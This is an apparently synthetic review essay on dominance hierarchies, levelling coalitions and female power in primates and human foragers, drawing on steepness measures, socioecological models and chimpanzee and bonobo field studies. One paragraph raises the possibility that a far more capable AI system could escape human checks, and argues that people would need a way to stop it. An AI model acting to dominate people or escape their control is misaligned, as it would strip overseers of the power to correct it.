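# Dominance hierarchies and egalitarianism in social species and human societies

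## What dominance and egalitarianism mean, and the question they raise

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking in which some members of a group regularly win contests against others. Most primates that live in groups form one, including the three African great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas). People who live in states also form hierarchies, and some of their rulers have far more power over others than any ape does. But many hunter-gatherers who live in small, mobile bands have no lasting hierarchy among their adults, or at least among their adult men. Some hunt or argue better than others, but nobody can give an order and count on the others to obey.

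In 1991 the anthropologist Bruce Knauft described the history of human political hierarchy as a U-shaped curve. Hierarchy was strong among ape-like ancestors, weak during a long egalitarian period, and grew stronger again over the past several thousand years. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who had lived in a formerly tribal Serbian community and later watched wild chimpanzees in Tanzania, took up the same curve in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He assumes that people lived as political equals for thousands of generations, until about twelve thousand years ago. By about five thousand years ago, more and more people lived in chiefdoms under privileged hereditary leaders, and a few chiefdoms grew into the first civilizations. Researchers infer the long egalitarian period from studies of recent foragers. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics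 of this inference think many early societies were settled and ranked.

The fall in hierarchy on the first side of the U, from apes to human foragers, could have many causes, because apes and humans differ in brains, language and weapons. The later rise is harder to attribute to biology, because the subjects of the first kings belonged to the same species as the foragers who had tolerated no kings. Anyone who thinks that intelligence makes social creatures fair has to explain that rise. The alternative is that fairness among equals lasts only while no party is much stronger than the rest combined.

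### Rank and steepness

Dominance is a relation between two individuals in which one usually threatens or attacks and the other gives way. The zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pattern in chickens in 1922, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from his work. An individual's rank is its place in the order formed by these pairwise relations.

In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich use the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, to explain why an animal would accept a low rank. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. Each can fight for all of it (hawk) or settle for a peaceful half (dove). A hawk takes everything from a dove. When two hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury with harm C. If C is larger than V, natural selection leads to a mixture in which animals play hawk a fraction V/C of the time, and fights waste much of the resource's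 value. Animals do better if they let a visible difference decide who plays hawk, such as body size, the result of their last fight, or which arrived first. In this model, the subordinate yields because fighting would do it more harm than the food is worth, not because it respects the other's claim.

Hierarchies of the same length can differ greatly in how much rank matters. Steepness is the difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring ranks. In *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies*, de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006) expressed it as a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose every pair of animals has ten contests in each of two invented groups of four. The higher-ranked animal wins nine of the ten in the steep group and six in the shallow one.

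| Group | Winner | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | A | – | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Steep | B | 1 | – | 9 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Steep | C | 1 | 1 | – | 9 | 1.1 |
| Steep | D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.3 |
| Shallow | A | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Shallow | B | 4 | – | 6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Shallow | C | 4 | 4 | – | 6 | 1.4 |
| Shallow | D | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 1.2 |

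An animal's score is the sum of its shares of contests won against each opponent, so A in the steep group gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. (The full measure gives extra credit for beating strong opponents, but it reduces to this sum when every pair has met.) Steepness is the slope, without the minus sign, of a straight line fitted to the scores plotted against rank. Scores fall by 0.8 per rank in the steep group and by 0.2 in the shallow one. Because ten contests are a small sample, de Vries and colleagues replace each share of wins with (wins + 0.5) / (contests + 1), which lowers the steepness values to about 0.73 and 0.18.

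The order is A, B, C, D in both groups, so a list of ranks would not show how the groups differ. The difference matters a great deal to D, who wins one contest in ten in the first group and four in ten in the second.

Primatologists often call a shallow hierarchy "egalitarian" and a steep one "despotic". Anthropologists call a group egalitarian only when no adult can command the others or keep them from resources. A shallow hierarchy may not meet that standard, since D loses most of its contests even in the shallow group. Calling a group "despotic" likewise requires more than a steep hierarchy, because the word implies that a few members take most of the resources or matings and the others cannot stop them.

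### How the weak restrain the strong

The table records only fights between two animals, but much of politics involves a third joining in. A coalition is two or more individuals acting together in a conflict against others. Suppose A has a strength of 5, B, C and D each have a strength of 2, and the strengths of allies add. A beats any one or two of them but loses to all three together. If A's strength were 7, no coalition of the others could beat it.

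Parity of power is a state in which no party can defeat or ignore the others when they act together. It holds when A has a strength of 5 and needs the others for something, but fails when A has a strength of 7. One party can be much stronger than any other and still have to take the rest into account, so parity does not require equal strength.

Levelling is collective action that stops an individual from gaining or using power over the group. A coalition that defeats the top animal is not necessarily levelling, because it may put one of its own members in the top position. Boehm argues that foragers level so thoroughly that they create a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten objected that such groups still have leaders, so resistance has weakened the hierarchy without reversing it. The disagreement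 is partly about words, since both sides describe people who actively resist domination. Boehm insists that they can never stop resisting, because ambitious individuals keep appearing.

Besides fighting, subordinates can push back with leverage, which is the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm it. Subordinate animals groom their superiors, watch for predators and help in hunts. Zeng and colleagues note that these services give leverage only where the dominant animal cannot compel them. A related check is the outside option, meaning what an individual would get by leaving the group or relationship. If a dominant animal benefits from company, it cannot treat its companions much worse than they would fare elsewhere, or they will leave. Even without parity, an A with a strength of 7 might treat B decently if it needed B as a lookout, because B would still have some leverage.

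### Prestige, and equality without sameness

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which relies on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely. They explain prestige as an exchange. People learn by copying, so they offer attention and favours to the most skilled people in return for staying close enough to learn from them.

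Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, describes subordinates who fear and avoid a dominant person but seek out a prestigious one. On her account, levelling coalitions act against coercion and mostly leave prestige alone, though foragers may well stop a skilled hunter from using his skill to claim a larger share of the meat.

In practice, prestige and dominance overlap. A respected leader attracts followers, who can hurt people on the leader's behalf. Zeng and colleagues point out that private property and public office can also turn admiration into control over what other people get. A fair test is whether the people who defer could stop. A band that follows a good tracker is free to ignore him later, but if ignoring him becomes dangerous, his prestige has turned into dominance.

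Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, list seven domains in which supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal: bodily capacities, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth and land, and reproduction. They propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most individuals secure their own resources, status and autonomy, even if outcomes are unequal. A society could meet this definition even if its members didn't value equality in general and merely disliked being bossed about and going hungry.

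Gender complicates any definition of egalitarianism. Boehm limits his claim to the "main political actors", those who take part when the whole band decides where to move or whether to fight. Adult men always belong to this group, while women belong only sometimes or in part. He also concedes that egalitarian principles can be very weak within the family. By the strict standard, a band that has no chief but in which husbands command their wives is egalitarian only among its men.

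### Two views of what keeps people equal

According to the convergence view, social intelligence tends to produce and sustain egalitarian fairness, because creatures that can imagine how others fare, remember who did what and discuss it will find that fair dealing serves them and will eventually value it. According to the parity view, egalitarian fairness lasts only as long as power is equal. Much depends on why individuals share. Fairness is strategic when they share because refusal, punishment or loss of reputation would leave them worse off, and intrinsic when they share because they care about the other party or about the division itself. Only intrinsic fairness can last after others lose the power to punish.

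The two views predict the same behavior while power is balanced, so a camp of foragers who share their meat is not by itself evidence for either. Their predictions differ when one party becomes much stronger. The convergence view predicts that the stronger party will keep sharing even though nobody could force it to, and that it will do so more reliably the more intelligent it is. On the parity view, it will start taking more once the others can neither defeat it nor harm it by leaving, though habit might delay the change. Sharing should then return if the weaker side becomes able to resist again.

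Both views come in versions too loose to test. This happens when defenders of convergence dismiss every tyrant as not intelligent enough, or when their opponents insist that every generous act by the strong must have had a hidden selfish motive.

Accounts of how the trough began show how closely intelligence and power are linked. Boehm credits hunting weapons, which made a bully easy to kill, and moral communities that could agree on what counted as bullying. Erdal and Whiten suggest that dominant individuals learned self-control as their rivals grew more cunning. Gleeson, in *The Mother’s Dilemma*, thinks females started it by joining forces against infanticidal males wherever food was plentiful enough for them to forage side by side. Nobody can observe this past, but in each proposal trying to dominate others becomes a less successful strategy, which is closer to the parity view than to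 the convergence view. Intelligence matters because it helps the weak form alliances, though it could also help the strong prevent them. Cheng notes that dominant individuals try to keep subordinates from allying, for instance by restricting information.

Boehm's thesis that equality needs endless vigilance puts him mostly on the parity side. But he also gives the convergence view some support, arguing that thousands of generations of levelling could have changed natural selection to favour genuine altruism. In that case, power came first and protected intrinsic fairness as it developed. He admits that the hypothesis is hard to confirm, and even if it is true, it applies to only one species with an unusual history.

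That limit matters for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, are improving quickly, and may become far more capable than people in general. Every human despot so far has had to sleep, has grown old, and has needed soldiers and farmers who might refuse. A highly capable AI system might have none of these weaknesses. If social intelligence reliably leads to fairness, the system's own intelligence would offer people some protection. But if fairness depends on parity, people would need to keep some way to stop the system, or something it could get only from them, and they would have to secure it before the gap in capability grew too wide. An AI system also has no primate ancestors, so it might lack both the ape's desire for rank and whatever altruism living in bands bred into humans.

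There are several kinds of evidence, with different limits. Comparisons across primate species can show which conditions go with steep hierarchies, but species differ in many ways at once. Field studies follow particular chimpanzees and bonobos as they gain and lose power. Ethnographers, the anthropologists who live with the people they describe, have recorded how foragers treat a would-be chief, and Boehm surveyed many of their accounts. Only archaeology reaches back before writing, but a large house or a rich grave is better evidence of wealth than of who obeyed whom. In laboratory games, experimenters can remove one player's power to refuse and keep everything else the same, but the stakes are usually small sums of money. Mathematical models can cover a case that no experiment can, a party stronger than all the others combined, but their results depend on their assumptions.

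## Comparisons across primate species

Some monkey species have strict dominance hierarchies, while others have almost none. Primatologists have mostly explained the difference by food. In their socioecological model, predators and food determine how females compete, which in turn determines how they treat one another. John Crook and John Gartlan started this work in 1966, Richard Wrangham extended it to relationships among females in 1980, and Carel van Schaik revised it in 1989. Sterck, Watts and van Schaik (1997), in *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates*, reviewed the evidence for the 1989 version and added to the model. The model focuses on females because a female's food supply strongly affects how many offspring she raises, whereas males mostly go where the females are.

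### From food to rank

The model starts with predation. Most primates that are active by day are safer in groups, because a group notices a predator sooner and each member is less likely to be caught. But group members eat the same food, and how they compete for it depends on whether a female can keep others away from it.

Suppose ten females find a fig tree with room for three. The three strongest feed and the others wait. This is contest competition, in which some animals exclude others and a female's share depends on her rank. An eleventh female who ranked last would not reduce what the top three eat. If the ten instead feed on small fruits scattered across a hillside, no female can guard them all, so each gets about a tenth of the fruit, or an eleventh if another joins. This is scramble competition, in which animals lose food only because others have already eaten it. A female's share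 then depends on the size of the group. Most real groups face a mixture of the two, as Berghänel, Marshall-Pescini and Range explain in *Socioecology and the role of scramble competition*.

Where females can gain a lot from contests within the group, high rank is valuable and they support their relatives in fights, so mothers, daughters and sisters hold neighbouring ranks. A female who moved to another group would lose these allies and meet resistance from the residents, so females stay in the group they were born in. Because females stay, groups tend to grow past their best size before they split, which makes the competition worse. Where food is too scattered to fight over, females gain little from rank, have few allies to lose and can leave.

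Contests between groups complicate this. Females who defend a feeding area together do better alongside relatives, who have more reason to join in, so they too stay at home. If contests within the group are also strong, high-ranking females need the low-ranking ones to help against the neighbours. A female who gets almost none of the food has little reason to help defend it. The model predicts that high-ranking females will then let the others eat. Sterck and colleagues name four types:

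| Type | Contests within the group | Contests between groups | Females stay in their birth group | Ranking among females | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal-Egalitarian | Weak | Weak | No | Weak or absent | Mountain gorilla |
| Resident-Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Yes | Weak or absent | Patas monkey |
| Resident-Nepotistic | Strong | Weak | Yes | Strict, by family | Long-tailed macaque |
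| Resident-Nepotistic-Tolerant | Strong | Strong | Yes | By family, but relaxed | Tonkean macaque |

"Egalitarian" here has the meaning primatologists give it, on a scale that Sterck and colleagues take from Sandra Vehrencamp. In her 1983 model, a dominant animal can take only so much before others leave. The term also covers only relations among females here. Mountain gorilla females have no formal hierarchy among themselves, but males formally dominate them, so the group is not egalitarian by anthropologists' standard.

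Under the model, patas females may be near-equals simply because none of them would gain much by dominating the rest, a possibility that neither the convergence view nor the parity view covers. This requires neither a sense of fairness nor a coalition to enforce it. The tolerant type is closer to the parity view, since low-ranking females have leverage through their ability to refuse to fight the neighbours. In the strict, family-ranked type, coalitions maintain the hierarchy. The ability to form alliances does not make ranks more equal if a female's best ally is her high-ranking mother.

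### Close relatives with different food

The most persuasive support comes from closely related populations that feed in different places. Sterck and colleagues describe two species of squirrel monkey with similar diets, group sizes and predation risks. In Peru, the monkeys feed in fairly large fruit trees, and the females have clear ranks and coalitions. In Costa Rica, they feed in stands of small trees that each bear very little fruit, and the females have neither ranks nor coalitions. Contests over food were more than 70 times as common in Peru.

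Baboons show a similar contrast. On an East African savannah with some concentrated food, females had clear ranks, and higher-ranking females ate more. In a mountain grassland where food was widely dispersed, females rarely interacted. The savannah females drove one another off food 61 times as often as the mountain females did. The effect of food is harder to isolate here than in the first comparison, because the mountains also had no predators, so the baboons could safely spread out.

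High rank should also bring larger benefits in species where contests matter more. Among long-tailed macaques, females of above-average rank had 1.21 times the birth rate of lower-ranking females. The ratio was 1.02 for Thomas langurs and 1.09 for mountain gorillas, both classed as Dispersal-Egalitarian. These differences fit the prediction, but three species are a very small sample.

In two studies from 1993, experimenters gave highly clumped food to hamadryas baboons, whose females normally have no strong ranks. The females formed a linear hierarchy, but they still fought back fairly often and never developed formal dominance.

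Some wild populations also fit the model poorly. Hanuman langur females in areas heavily disturbed by people form linear hierarchies without the family alliances the model predicts. Sterck and colleagues suggest that habitat loss crowded the langurs faster than they could adapt. That may be right, but it also explains away a failed prediction.

### Tests across many species

A few pairs of species can be chosen to fit almost any theory, so larger samples are a harder test. *Rates of agonism among female primates* (Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig, 2013) compared rates of aggression and submission among females in 44 wild groups of 23 species. Early versions of the model predicted more conflict among fruit-eaters, on the assumption that fruit grows in patches worth defending and leaves do not. There was no such relationship, and the trend ran the other way except among the cercopithecines, the subfamily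 that includes macaques and baboons. Conflict was more frequent in larger groups, and possibly in species that spend more time on the ground. But young leaves sometimes grow in small, valuable patches too, so fruit-eating is a crude measure of whether an animal can defend its food. The result is stronger evidence against using that measure than against the model itself.

Koenig, Scarry and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in grouping patterns, mating systems, and social structure*, tested the model's next prediction, that females who often fight over food should have one-sided relationships, in which the same female wins again and again. Across 22 groups from 19 populations of 16 species, they found no link between the rate of conflict and how one-sided relationships were. Entire branches of the primate family tree differed in how one-sided their relationships were, but within a branch, the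 differences more or less matched the model's predictions. Koenig and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be useful only for comparing related species.

A weakness of Koenig and colleagues' test is that it used conflict in every context, because too few studies had counted fights over food separately. A settled hierarchy can also make fights rarer, because an animal that expects to lose avoids fighting. Groups with strict ranks might therefore have low rates of conflict, even where food is well worth fighting over.

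Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, found more conflict in species with relatively large brains. They also found that larger groups had more conflict overall but less between any given pair. The finding on brain size does not support the convergence view, since one might expect larger-brained species to quarrel less if social intelligence made primates fairer. However, brain size is only a rough guide to social intelligence, and frequent quarrels can mean that subordinates are willing to challenge dominant animals.

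Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, found that benefits were no more closely related to rank in groups with steeper hierarchies, although a steep hierarchy would be expected to give high-ranking animals more of what the group competes for. They used 153 data points from 64 groups of 27 species. Each data point measured how closely rank was related to one benefit in one group: offspring produced, infants surviving their first year, matings or food. They calculated rank and steepness in four different ways and fitted eight statistical models, and steepness did not significantly improve any of them. The result was the same when they kept only the groups with a clearly linear hierarchy.

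High rank generally brings benefits, but these are not reliably larger where subordinates lose nearly every fight, perhaps because subordinates can feed at the edge of the group, trade grooming for access or find allies. On Huang and colleagues' evidence, we could not use the win rates in the previous section's two invented groups to predict in which group the lowest-ranking animal's infants were more likely to survive. Their sample is weighted heavily toward macaques, and nearly three quarters of the data points concern matings or food, which do not always lead to more offspring. Even so, a steep hierarchy is weak evidence that a group is despotic in the strict sense.

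### Macaques and the weight of ancestry

Macaques are useful for comparison because the roughly two dozen species share a basic social structure, in which females stay in their birth group and males leave, but differ greatly in how they treat subordinates. The primatologist Bernard Thierry sorted them into four grades of tolerance. Rhesus and Japanese macaques are in grade 1, the least tolerant. Long-tailed and pig-tailed macaques are in grade 2, Barbary and stump-tailed macaques in grade 3, and the Tonkean and crested macaques of the Indonesian island of Sulawesi in grade 4.

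When a high-ranking rhesus macaque attacks, the victim usually flees or submits, and the two seldom reconcile afterwards. Among the more tolerant Tonkean macaques, the victim often protests or fights back, and reconciliation is common. Berghänel and colleagues expect tolerant groups to quarrel more often than strict ones, but less fiercely.

The socioecological model explains the tolerance of Sulawesi macaques as a result of contests between groups, and groups there do clash when food is short. However, Sterck and colleagues had only one detailed field study of a tolerant species, and shared ancestry is a rival explanation. Huang and colleagues note that closely related macaque species tend to have similarly steep hierarchies. The Sulawesi species are close relatives, so their tolerance may have evolved once, in a shared ancestor. If it did, the species should not be counted as independent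 evidence for the model.

Researchers can correct for this by including the family tree in their statistics, as Huang and colleagues did. The correction prevents double counting but can't add independent cases. Ancestry can also explain only why a style of dominance lasts after conditions change, not why it arose. Captive primates do tend to keep the social structure typical of their species, which suggests that individuals have limited room to adjust.

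### The hurricane on Cayo Santiago

In September 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico that is home to about 1,500 rhesus macaques. Over the next few years, nearly half of the daytime temperature readings in exposed places were above 40°C. Shade was 7°C cooler on average, but it had become scarce. Testard, Shergold and colleagues (*Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, 2024) had expected the monkeys to become less tolerant and more aggressive, because animals usually compete harder for scarce resources and because rhesus macaques are so despotic.

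The monkeys instead spent more time close together after the storm, and aggression declined. Testard and colleagues used ten years of observations of 790 adults in seven groups. Their measure of how likely a monkey was to be within two metres of another rose from an average of 0.18 before the storm to 0.58 in the year after it. It then fell partway back, but was still above the old level five years after the storm. Crowding under the remaining trees does not fully explain the change, because the monkeys also spent almost twice as much time near one another in the cool of the morning, often in the open.

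Companions seem to have helped the monkeys survive after the storm. Testard and colleagues tracked 431 adults, of whom 155 died. For every 13 or so additional companions, a monkey's risk of death was about 42% lower. The number of companions did not predict survival before the storm, as it should have if healthy monkeys simply attracted more company. Company in the hot afternoons also predicted survival better than company in the mornings, which suggests that the benefit came from sharing shade.

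On a simple reading, the socioecological model does not predict that these monkeys would tolerate one another in the shade. Small patches of a scarce, valuable resource should lead to contests, especially in a species so strict about rank. A defender of the model could reply that a monkey does not use up shade by sitting in it, as it would use up figs by eating them. Several monkeys can also fit behind one trunk, and chasing others away in that heat is exhausting. If keeping others out is not worth the effort, the model should predict tolerance, but this depends on details of shade that a general theory of competition leaves open. The reply is plausible, but Testard and colleagues knew these monkeys well and still predicted the opposite. Because the model can be made to fit either outcome afterwards, the observed tolerance is only weak evidence for it.

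The monkeys' behavior after the storm shows that ancestry does not fully determine social behavior, even in a grade 1 macaque. It changed within a year, far too soon for them to have evolved greater intelligence or a new temperament. The most likely cause is that driving others away had become less worthwhile. It is unclear whether the hierarchy itself became flatter, because Testard and colleagues measured closeness and aggression, not who won contests. High-ranking monkeys may still have had the best spots.

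Other animals have also become more sociable after disasters, at least for a time. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* cites Atlantic spotted dolphins and red-backed fairy wrens as examples. But Lauren Brent, one of the macaque researchers, cautioned in a University of Exeter announcement that some species may be less flexible.

### Power between males and females

The model focused on females, and van Schaik himself noted in *Social Evolution in Primates* that the ecological approach ignored relationships between the sexes. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) have since compared those relationships in 253 populations of 121 species, in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*. Contests between a male and a female made up nearly half of all contests.

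Huchard and colleagues had data on who won contests between males and females in 151 of the populations. Males won more than 90% of these contests in 25 populations (17%), and females won more than 90% in 20 (13%). The other 106 fell in between, a broad category that includes populations in which males won 80% of contests. In group-living species, females won only 18% of contests on average, compared with 82% in solitary species and 92% in species that live in pairs.

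Huchard and colleagues tested five explanations for why females dominate males in some species and not in others.

| Hypothesis | Why females would win | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive control | Males must bargain with females who can refuse or choose mates | Clear support |
| Female competition | Females who compete hard with each other are better able to beat males | Substantial support, but no clear effect of harsh or unpredictable climates |
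| Offspring safety | Mothers can risk a fight when their infants are out of danger | Partial support, with different patterns in lemurs and other primates |
| Female bonding | Female relatives and allies back one another | Limited support: females win more where they stay in their birth group, but not where they form coalitions |
| Self-organization | Males who lose fights to other males drop below some females | Weak support: the ratio of males to females matters, but not the number of males or how often they fight each other |

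The best-supported hypothesis is that females have leverage where males cannot force them to mate, because a male then has a reason not to antagonize a female. Females have more power in species that live in trees, where they can escape more easily. Strict female dominance occurred in 53% of monogamous populations and in none of the polygynous ones, where one male mates with several females. In species whose males and females are the same size, females won a median of 84% of contests against males. Being moderately larger did not guarantee males the advantage, but it shifted rapidly to them once they were more than 50% heavier than females.

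That pattern fits the parity view. Females' leverage matters a lot when the difference in strength is modest and much less when it is large. The 50% figure is not a sharp threshold, though. Large males, polygyny and life on the ground tend to occur together, and Huchard and colleagues tested each factor separately, so they cannot tell how much of the effect is due to size alone.

The lack of an effect from coalitions is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weak restrain the strong by joining forces. Bonobo females do form coalitions against males, but Huchard and colleagues suspect that bonobos took an unusual route to female power. The socioecological model makes the missing effect less surprising. In that model, females often form coalitions against other females, so knowing that a species forms coalitions is of little use without knowing whom they are against.

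### From other primates to humans

Comparisons like these don't establish which factor causes the other. Females win more contests in species where they remain in their birth group, perhaps because familiar surroundings and relatives give them power. Huchard and colleagues suggest the reverse, that females who already have power can choose to stay. The hurricane is better evidence of a cause because many of the same monkeys lived both before and after it, but it was one storm on one island.

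Huchard and colleagues think that power between the sexes was probably balanced or moderately uneven among human ancestors, because men are only moderately larger than women and human groups and mating arrangements are unusually flexible. The primate family tree does little to narrow this down. Strict male dominance is concentrated among great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the part of the tree to which humans belong, yet bonobo females won between 48% and 79% of their contests with males.

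Political hierarchy among humans is even harder to place, because comparisons across species usually give each one a typical position, and humans have lived both in bands without chiefs and in empires. Food may account for some of that range, since grain in a granary, like fruit in a fig tree, is easier to guard than food spread across a hillside. But a few strong individuals could also try to keep a large animal carcass, and many hunter-gatherers share the meat throughout the camp. Under the model, we would expect a contest over the meat, so something else must be preventing one.

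## Field studies of chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. They are equally close to us because their lineage separated from ours before splitting in two about two million years ago. Both species live in communities of several males and females that break up into smaller parties during the day. Males are larger than females and usually stay where they were born, while females move away. But male chimpanzees dominate females, while bonobo females often outrank males. Nobody knows which arrangement is older. In the University of Minnesota's *belligerent bonobos*, the primatologist Michael Wilson says that the ancestor we share with them was probably very different from all three species.

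### Chimpanzee males and their allies

A male chimpanzee outranks every female in his community before he is fully grown. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,309 hours of observations of 14 males at Gombe in Tanzania. These males attacked or threatened females 211 times, and females did the same to them 12 times. The more aggressive males mated more often with females whose sexual swellings (the swollen skin that roughly signals fertility) were at their largest.

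Male chimpanzees compete for rank with the help of allies. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), Frans de Waal described how Yeroen, an old male at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, lost the alpha, or top, rank to Luit. Yeroen then helped a younger male, Nikkie, overthrow Luit. Nikkie became the alpha, and Yeroen regained some of his access to females. In the wild, Toshisada Nishida watched an ageing male in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains switch his support between two stronger rivals, each of whom needed that support to hold the top rank. In both groups a coalition could remove an alpha, but another male then took his place.

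The position is more powerful in some places than in others. In *Egalitarian despots*, Kaburu and Newton-Fisher (2015) calculated the steepness of male hierarchies in four chimpanzee communities, using their own observations and older records.

| Community | Period | Steepness among males |
|---|---|---|
| Sonso, Uganda | 1994–95 | 0.40 |
| Sonso, Uganda | 2003–04 | 0.70 |
| M-group, Tanzania | 1985–86 | 0.22 |
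| M-group, Tanzania | 1992 | 0.57 |
| M-group, Tanzania | 2011, before the alpha's death | 0.30 |
| M-group, Tanzania | 2011, after the alpha's death | 0.26 |
| North-group, Ivory Coast | 1993 | 0.39 |
| Kanyawara, Uganda | 1998 | 0.39 |

The lowest value is probably an underestimate, because many pairs of males had no recorded fights that year. Even without it, steepness in M-group roughly halved between 1992 and 2011, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. Hierarchies were shallower when more males were between 20 and 30 years old. In M-group in 2011, seven of the ten males were in that age range, compared with three of eight at Sonso in 2003–04. Males of similar age may be more evenly matched, which would fit the parity view. However, six of the eight values come from only two communities.

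The steepness of the hierarchy also affected how useful different males were as allies. At Sonso, the three top males provided 78% of the support that males gave one another in fights. Lower-ranking males mostly groomed those above them, and males groomed those who supported them more. In M-group, the top three provided only 44% of the support, and males exchanged grooming for grooming but not for help in fights. When a few strong males are the most useful allies, lower-ranking males have a reason to seek their support instead of joining forces against them.

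In 2011, a gang of chimpanzees from M-group killed the group's alpha. The hierarchy more or less collapsed, and its steepness of 0.26 was no longer statistically distinguishable from what random fight outcomes would produce. But males attacked one another more often than before and groomed in shorter bouts, because they were still competing for rank rather than agreeing to do without it. Even when M-group was calmest, it was "egalitarian" only among its males.

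### Three explanations for the power of bonobo females

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares six wild communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, using observations made between 1993 and 2021. The data cover 30 community-years (one community observed in one year). A typical community had 6 males and 11 females aged ten or older.

They tested three hypotheses, all of which also appear in some form in Huchard and colleagues' comparison of primate species:

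- **Self-organization.** Losing one fight makes an animal more likely to lose the next, so some males drop below females where males often fight one another. Females should therefore have more power where males make up a larger share of the community.
- **Reproductive control.** A male gains less from force if he cannot keep a fertile female to himself. Guarding one female is harder when several have maximal swellings at once, so females should have more power in years when this happens often.
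- **Female coalitions.** Females who attack males together teach them to give way. Females should have more power where they form coalitions more often.

Surbeck and colleagues measured female power in two ways. One was the share of male-female conflicts that ended with the male submitting, for instance by fleeing or moving aside. The other was the share of a community's males that the average female outranked, based on the same kind of score as the steepness measure. They had the first measure for all 30 community-years, but had the second, along with reliable counts of swellings and coalitions, for only 15, from five communities.

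Females won 1,099 of the 1,786 conflicts (61%) and outranked 70% of the males on average. Many accounts of the research also cite a figure of 85%, which is the share of female coalitions that targeted males, not the share of conflicts that females won.

Female win rates varied widely around the averages. Females won 18% of conflicts in the Ekalakala community in 2016, but 98% in neighbouring Kokoalongo in 2020, when every adult female outranked every male. A female held the top rank in 7 of the 15 community-years with data on rank. Barbara Fruth, who has led one of the field stations for 30 years, therefore prefers to speak of "high status rather than unchallenged dominance" (Max Planck Society, *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity*, 2025).

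### How strong is the link with coalitions?

The share of males in a community ranged from 24% to 57%, but it had no detectable relationship with female power. Neither did the share of days on which two or more females had maximal swellings. Only coalitions did. The main model for the share of conflicts won is a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.80 + 0.76 × C − 0.03 × S

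Here p is the chance that the female wins a conflict, C is the frequency of female coalitions and S is the overlap in swellings. C and S are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, after a transformation that reduces the influence of extreme coalition counts. The full model also allows for other differences between communities and years. When C and S are both average, p is about 69%. It rises to about 83% if coalitions are one standard deviation more frequent, and falls to about 51% if they are one standard deviation less frequent. Changing the overlap in swellings by one standard deviation barely affects p.

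Surbeck and colleagues also fitted versions of the model in which the effect of coalitions could differ between communities. This test is stricter because a strong pattern in one or two communities has less influence on the result. For each version, they checked whether a model with both coalitions and swellings improved on one with neither.

| Measure of female power | Can the coalition effect vary by community? | Estimated effect of coalitions | p-value for coalitions | p-value for both factors together |
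|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts won | No | 0.76 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Conflicts won | Yes | 0.72 | 0.059 | 0.002 |
| Males outranked | No | 0.46 | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Males outranked | Yes | 0.43 | 0.083 | 0.221 |

The estimated effect hardly changes between versions, but it becomes less certain. The results for rank are weaker than those for conflicts won. When Surbeck and colleagues counted only coalitions against males, the coalition effect was statistically significant in all four versions, though the combined test still failed in the two stricter ones. One could hardly expect clearer results from only 15 community-years. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

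Finding no effect of swellings does not rule out reproductive leverage either. In an earlier study of one of these communities, females were more likely to win conflicts with males when their swellings were largest. Surbeck and colleagues still think that hidden ovulation may have made male coercion less worthwhile as bonobos evolved. All bonobo females share that trait, so it could raise female power in every community without explaining why communities differ.

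### Cause or consequence

Coalitions are rare. Observers saw one about every 11 days on average in Kokoalongo, where they were most common, and about one every 200 days in the Fekako community. The measures of female power also come mostly from conflicts between two animals, so if coalitions matter, they must do so mainly by changing what males expect. Fruth describes females screaming so loudly that "you have to block your ears" as they chase a male through the trees. Males sometimes stay away from the community for days or weeks afterwards. Serious injuries seem uncommon, occurring in at most 2 of 57 attacks on males in two of the communities, but a male who remembers such a chase has good reason to give way to a single female.

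Causation could also run the other way: Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler (2008), in *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, pointed out that females who already dominate males may find it easier to join coalitions against them. They also thought coalitions were too rare to explain, on their own, why females dominate more males in groups with a higher proportion of males. The bonobo data cannot settle the direction of causation, because the researchers did not prevent females from forming coalitions and test whether their power declined.

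The absence of males' mothers might also explain both female power and female coalitions. Bonobo mothers help their adult sons compete with other males, and in at least two communities the top male's mother was present. In Kokoalongo, where females were very powerful, no adult male had a living mother in the community. Males without mothers may be easier to defeat and to gang up on. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fekako's males had no mothers there either and its females formed the fewest coalitions. The number of females may also matter. Surbeck and colleagues reasonably did not adjust their coalition counts for it, because a male cares how often he is attacked, not how many potential attackers there are.

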